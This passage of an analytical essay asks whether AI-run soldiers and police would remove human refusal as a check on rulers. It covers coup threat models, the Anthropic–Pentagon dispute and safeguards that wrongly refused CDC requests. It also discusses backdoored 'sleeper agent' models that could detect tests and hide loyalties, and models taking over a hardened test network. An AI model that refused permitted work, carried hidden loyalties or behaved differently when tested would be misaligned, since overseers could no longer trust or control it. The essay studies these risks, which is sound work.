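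Another Ukrainian unit reported that a robot with a heavy machine gun had held one position for about 45 days in 2025. People steered it from a distance and regularly brought it back for ammunition, batteries and repairs. Holding a single position against soldiers who may be shot is much simpler than controlling a town full of civilians.

### The argument that replacement removes the last check

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest version of this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that AI systems loyal to one person could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose refusal to cooperate now limits even a dictator. Such systems could break a strike by doing the strikers' jobs. The ruler could later replace even the people who had helped him take power, so he would not have to keep them happy.

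A democracy might build such a force without meaning to. In one scenario, a country under threat from a rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first when the two conflict. The robots then obey some illegal orders, including some that could enable a coup.

Davidson and colleagues also point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way. Putting down a national revolt takes far more force. So a partly automated army could be dangerous to a government long before it could hold down a population by itself.

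The argument depends on AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks like planning, hacking and designing weapons, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. For now, the main obstacle to replacing police officers is ability rather than cost, because robots can't do things like handcuff a struggling man.

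Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument about autocracies in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that machines would lack the limit most people have on how cruel they will be. The four tools he fears most, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, are swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI that advises on strategy. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* quotes a passage in which he imagines "millions or billions" of armed drones.

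Amodei would let democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He rejects mass surveillance and propaganda aimed at a country's own citizens. He finds autonomous weapons a harder case, because a democracy may need them against an autocracy that has them. The Decoder reports that his main worry about these weapons is too few "fingers on the button".

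Human reluctance to shoot did not restrain Iran's government in January 2026, but it had spent decades buying its security forces' loyalty. A ruler with obedient machines could stop paying for loyalty, so automation might help even a government whose forces already shoot when ordered to. It would also remove the chance of them one day refusing.

### Who would still be needed

An unmanned force can still need many people. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock, and fewer than 100 for a mission by an F-16 fighter, which carries a pilot. Small modern drones need far fewer, but people still have to charge and repair them and update their software.

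These people could stop the machines at very different speeds. Data centres usually keep enough generator fuel for a day or more, so a strike by power workers could affect them within days. Drones would wear out over weeks or months if repair crews stopped work. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers could switch it off in minutes, but may be unable to if the government keeps a copy on its own computers. Chip makers would be slowest, because a government can keep using the chips it has for years.

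Chip makers might still prevent a government from building a large automated force. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. Both need their governments' permission to export some products. This gives foreign governments leverage, but they may have no interest in helping protesters. China, for example, used its control over drone parts to help Myanmar's army.

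A small group has some advantages over a large one in resisting a ruler. Fifty engineers can easily meet and agree on a plan, and each one who refuses makes a noticeable difference. They have rare skills, and many could earn a good living abroad. But a ruler can more easily pay off and watch so few people, and can keep their families close by. Engineers also have less reason to refuse, because one who restarts a server may never learn what it was used for, whereas a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows what he is about to do.

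Their leverage depends above all on whether somebody else can do the job. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse, but other companies, including Palantir, continued the work. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit from some of its cloud services after *The Guardian* reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls there. According to the newspaper, the unit quickly moved the data out and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

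### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

The most direct test of a supplier's leverage began in late 2025, and the fullest account of it is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

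That autumn the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. American agencies can, for example, buy phone location records without a warrant. Few agencies have the staff to turn such records into a file on every citizen, but a language model might do it cheaply. A court brief by two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), described the breadth of the data that agencies collect and supported Anthropic's call for limits.

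On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that the Department had "many other vendors to choose from". He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Forcing Anthropic to provide Claude would make sense only if the government needed the company, in which case shutting it out would not. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk. President Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

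Replacing Claude took more than six months. On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that relying on one model had been a mistake and that the Department now wanted several. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reason to play down any difficulty, but the government managed the change even if it was harder than they admit.

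The courts have disagreed about the ban. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, although the Department was free to choose another supplier. The government plans to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate designation under a different law by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court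 to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's leverage was weak partly because its limits on how the Department could use Claude existed only in a contract. It could not see how the Department used Claude, and it had no technical way to enforce the limits. It would probably have learned of a breach only if someone inside the government had reported it. If AI systems replaced government staff, fewer people would be able to report one.

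The larger reason was competition. Suppose four companies can each supply a good enough model, and each has an even chance of refusing a government's terms. If they decide independently, the government has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one that accepts. One supplier is enough, but a government needs most of its soldiers, so an army is in serious trouble if half of them refuse.

Companies do not decide entirely independently, however. Employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department within a day or so of the ban, and said the agreement reflected similar principles on surveillance and the use of force. If engineers at every leading company insisted on the same limits, a government would have much more trouble finding another supplier.

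The case is an imperfect test of whether suppliers could stop repression. The Department said it wanted Claude for lawful purposes, and the dispute did not show that it was planning mass surveillance. The Decoder notes that critics also question Anthropic's motives. They accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition, and point to its Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps immigration authorities track migrants. An autocrat would also have more ways to pressure a domestic supplier, which could not count on independent courts or a free press.

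### Machines that do not obey

Training an AI system does not guarantee that it will do what its owner wants. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because of safeguards meant for the general public. Nobody had intended to obstruct the agency, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Similar refusals by an automated police system during an uprising could be disastrous for the ruler, who might have only hours to fix them.

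Appeals judges also raised this worry at a hearing in May. One said the government might still fear that "the model is still unpredictable", and another called the model a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the California court noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so changing supplier does not remove the problem.

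Machines secretly loyal to someone else would be worse for the ruler than machines that occasionally refused orders. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Davidson and colleagues fear that the head of an AI company could plant hidden behaviour on a larger scale, by having his AI systems build later systems that secretly obey him. The armed forces might then buy weapons that passed every test but still followed his orders.

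A ruler can test the software that controls his machines in ten thousand simulated riots, but he has no harmless way to find out whether his soldiers would shoot their neighbours. The simulations help only if the software behaves the same way in a real riot, and software secretly designed to serve someone else might detect the tests and behave differently in them. A cautious ruler would probably keep some human troops in case the machines failed, so he would still depend on soldiers.

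Machines that disobeyed a ruler would not necessarily help the public. Protesters would gain if the machines refused to fire on them, but if the machines secretly obeyed a general or a company director, the public would only get a new ruler, as Egypt did when its slave soldiers overthrew their masters. AI systems with aims that nobody chose could endanger both the ruler and the public.

### Breaking into all the machines at once

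Software can fail everywhere on the same day, whereas soldiers defect individually or by the regiment. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Davidson and colleagues argue that an attacker might deliberately do something similar to an automated army, particularly if one company's AI had designed most of its systems and reused the same code. The attacker would not need to control every machine, because he could disable some and use the rest.

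AI has become much better at this kind of attack in 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes tests of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models took it over without human help in every completed run, and both found new security weaknesses. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April.

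These results do not show that an AI model could take over an army. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake had given the models extra access at the start. People or other AI systems would be watching a military network, which might also be physically separated from the internet. But each attempt costs so little that an attacker could afford thousands, and defenders would have to find and repair the weaknesses first. In his essay, Amodei says he expects that sufficiently powerful AI could break into any computer system in the world.

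Hackers have already used surveillance systems against the governments that run them. In 2021 a group called the Cyber Partisans broke into the databases of Belarus's Interior Ministry and took passport records and recordings of tapped phone calls. The breach embarrassed the government and exposed some of its officers, but President Lukashenko stayed in power. In Iran, the traffic cameras used to watch the public may have made the country's ruler, Khamenei, less safe. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that Israel had had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years, and had used them to follow senior officials' bodyguards before it killed him.

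The people best placed to exploit such weaknesses are foreign intelligence agencies, insiders and companies with the most advanced AI. Protesters could benefit if someone disabled the police drones at the right moment, but they would depend on that person, who might want to use the drones himself.

### Proposals for keeping a check

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups. If this worked, machines could be a more reliable check than soldiers, who tend to wait for one another before refusing. If one of a group of identical machines refused an order, the others probably would too.

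But a machine that obeys the law protects people only if the law does. An autocrat with an obedient parliament can make almost any order legal. Bahrain's king declared a state of emergency the day before his forces cleared the Pearl Roundabout. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that even in a democracy, it is unclear what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. A ruler might also give the machine false information, for example that unarmed protesters are terrorists, or replace it with a version that refuses fewer orders.

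Armed forces have their own reasons to object to AI that can refuse orders. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. A commander may not trust a weapon that could reject his order as illegal in the middle of a battle. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court accepted this kind of fear as a reason to exclude a supplier. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the Department considered authorised. If other courts agree, companies that sell AI to the government will have a strong reason not to train it to refuse.

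Another proposal is to divide control so that no one person can command enough machines for a coup. Orders might need approval from several senior officers, and perhaps a judge. Davidson and colleagues also want armed forces to buy from several independent AI developers, so that one hidden loyalty or software flaw would not affect every weapon.

Splitting a drone force into separate fleets makes a total takeover less likely but gives attackers more targets. Suppose attackers have a 5 per cent chance each year of taking over a country's only drone fleet. If the government splits it into four equal fleets with separate software, and each independently faces the same risk, the chance of losing at least half the drones falls to 1.4 per cent, but the chance of losing at least one fleet rises to 18.5 per cent. A quarter of the drones might be enough to seize the capital if the other fleets were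 slow to respond.

Buying from several developers also makes it easier to replace one that refuses. Michael wants the Pentagon to have several models so that it doesn't depend on any one company, and Davidson and colleagues recommend something very similar as protection against coups. Having several suppliers makes a secret takeover harder, but it also leaves them less able to check the government itself.

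Dividing control among subordinates can leave their leader as powerful as before. Two officers must turn their keys together to launch an American nuclear missile, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Requiring a ruler to get other people's approval limits him only if some of them are people he cannot dismiss. Waiting for their approval could be dangerous in a war, and a ruler could cite that danger to abolish the requirement. Sania and colleagues add that when several bodies share an AI system, each can blame the others, so nobody is held responsible for abuses.

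Governments could also limit what they use AI for. The European Union's AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public, with exceptions such as searching for missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, where the danger of automated repression is greatest. Contracts could fill some of the gap, and Davidson and colleagues argue that a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. But the Anthropic dispute shows that this may matter little when the government can switch suppliers.

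Limits set by companies also face a democratic objection. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because voters can hold officials to account but not companies. This is a good argument for having legislatures set the limits. It is weaker when the danger is that voters will lose control of their government, because the officials Thayer would trust with the decision are then the ones who need restraining.

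Any limits on replacing police and soldiers with machines are easiest to adopt in the countries that need them least. An established democracy might ban armed police drones and keep to the ban for decades, while a government like Iran's would never agree to one. Democracies could refuse to sell such governments the chips, drones and software they need, as some already do with advanced chips. That would slow them down, but probably not for long if China were willing to supply them.
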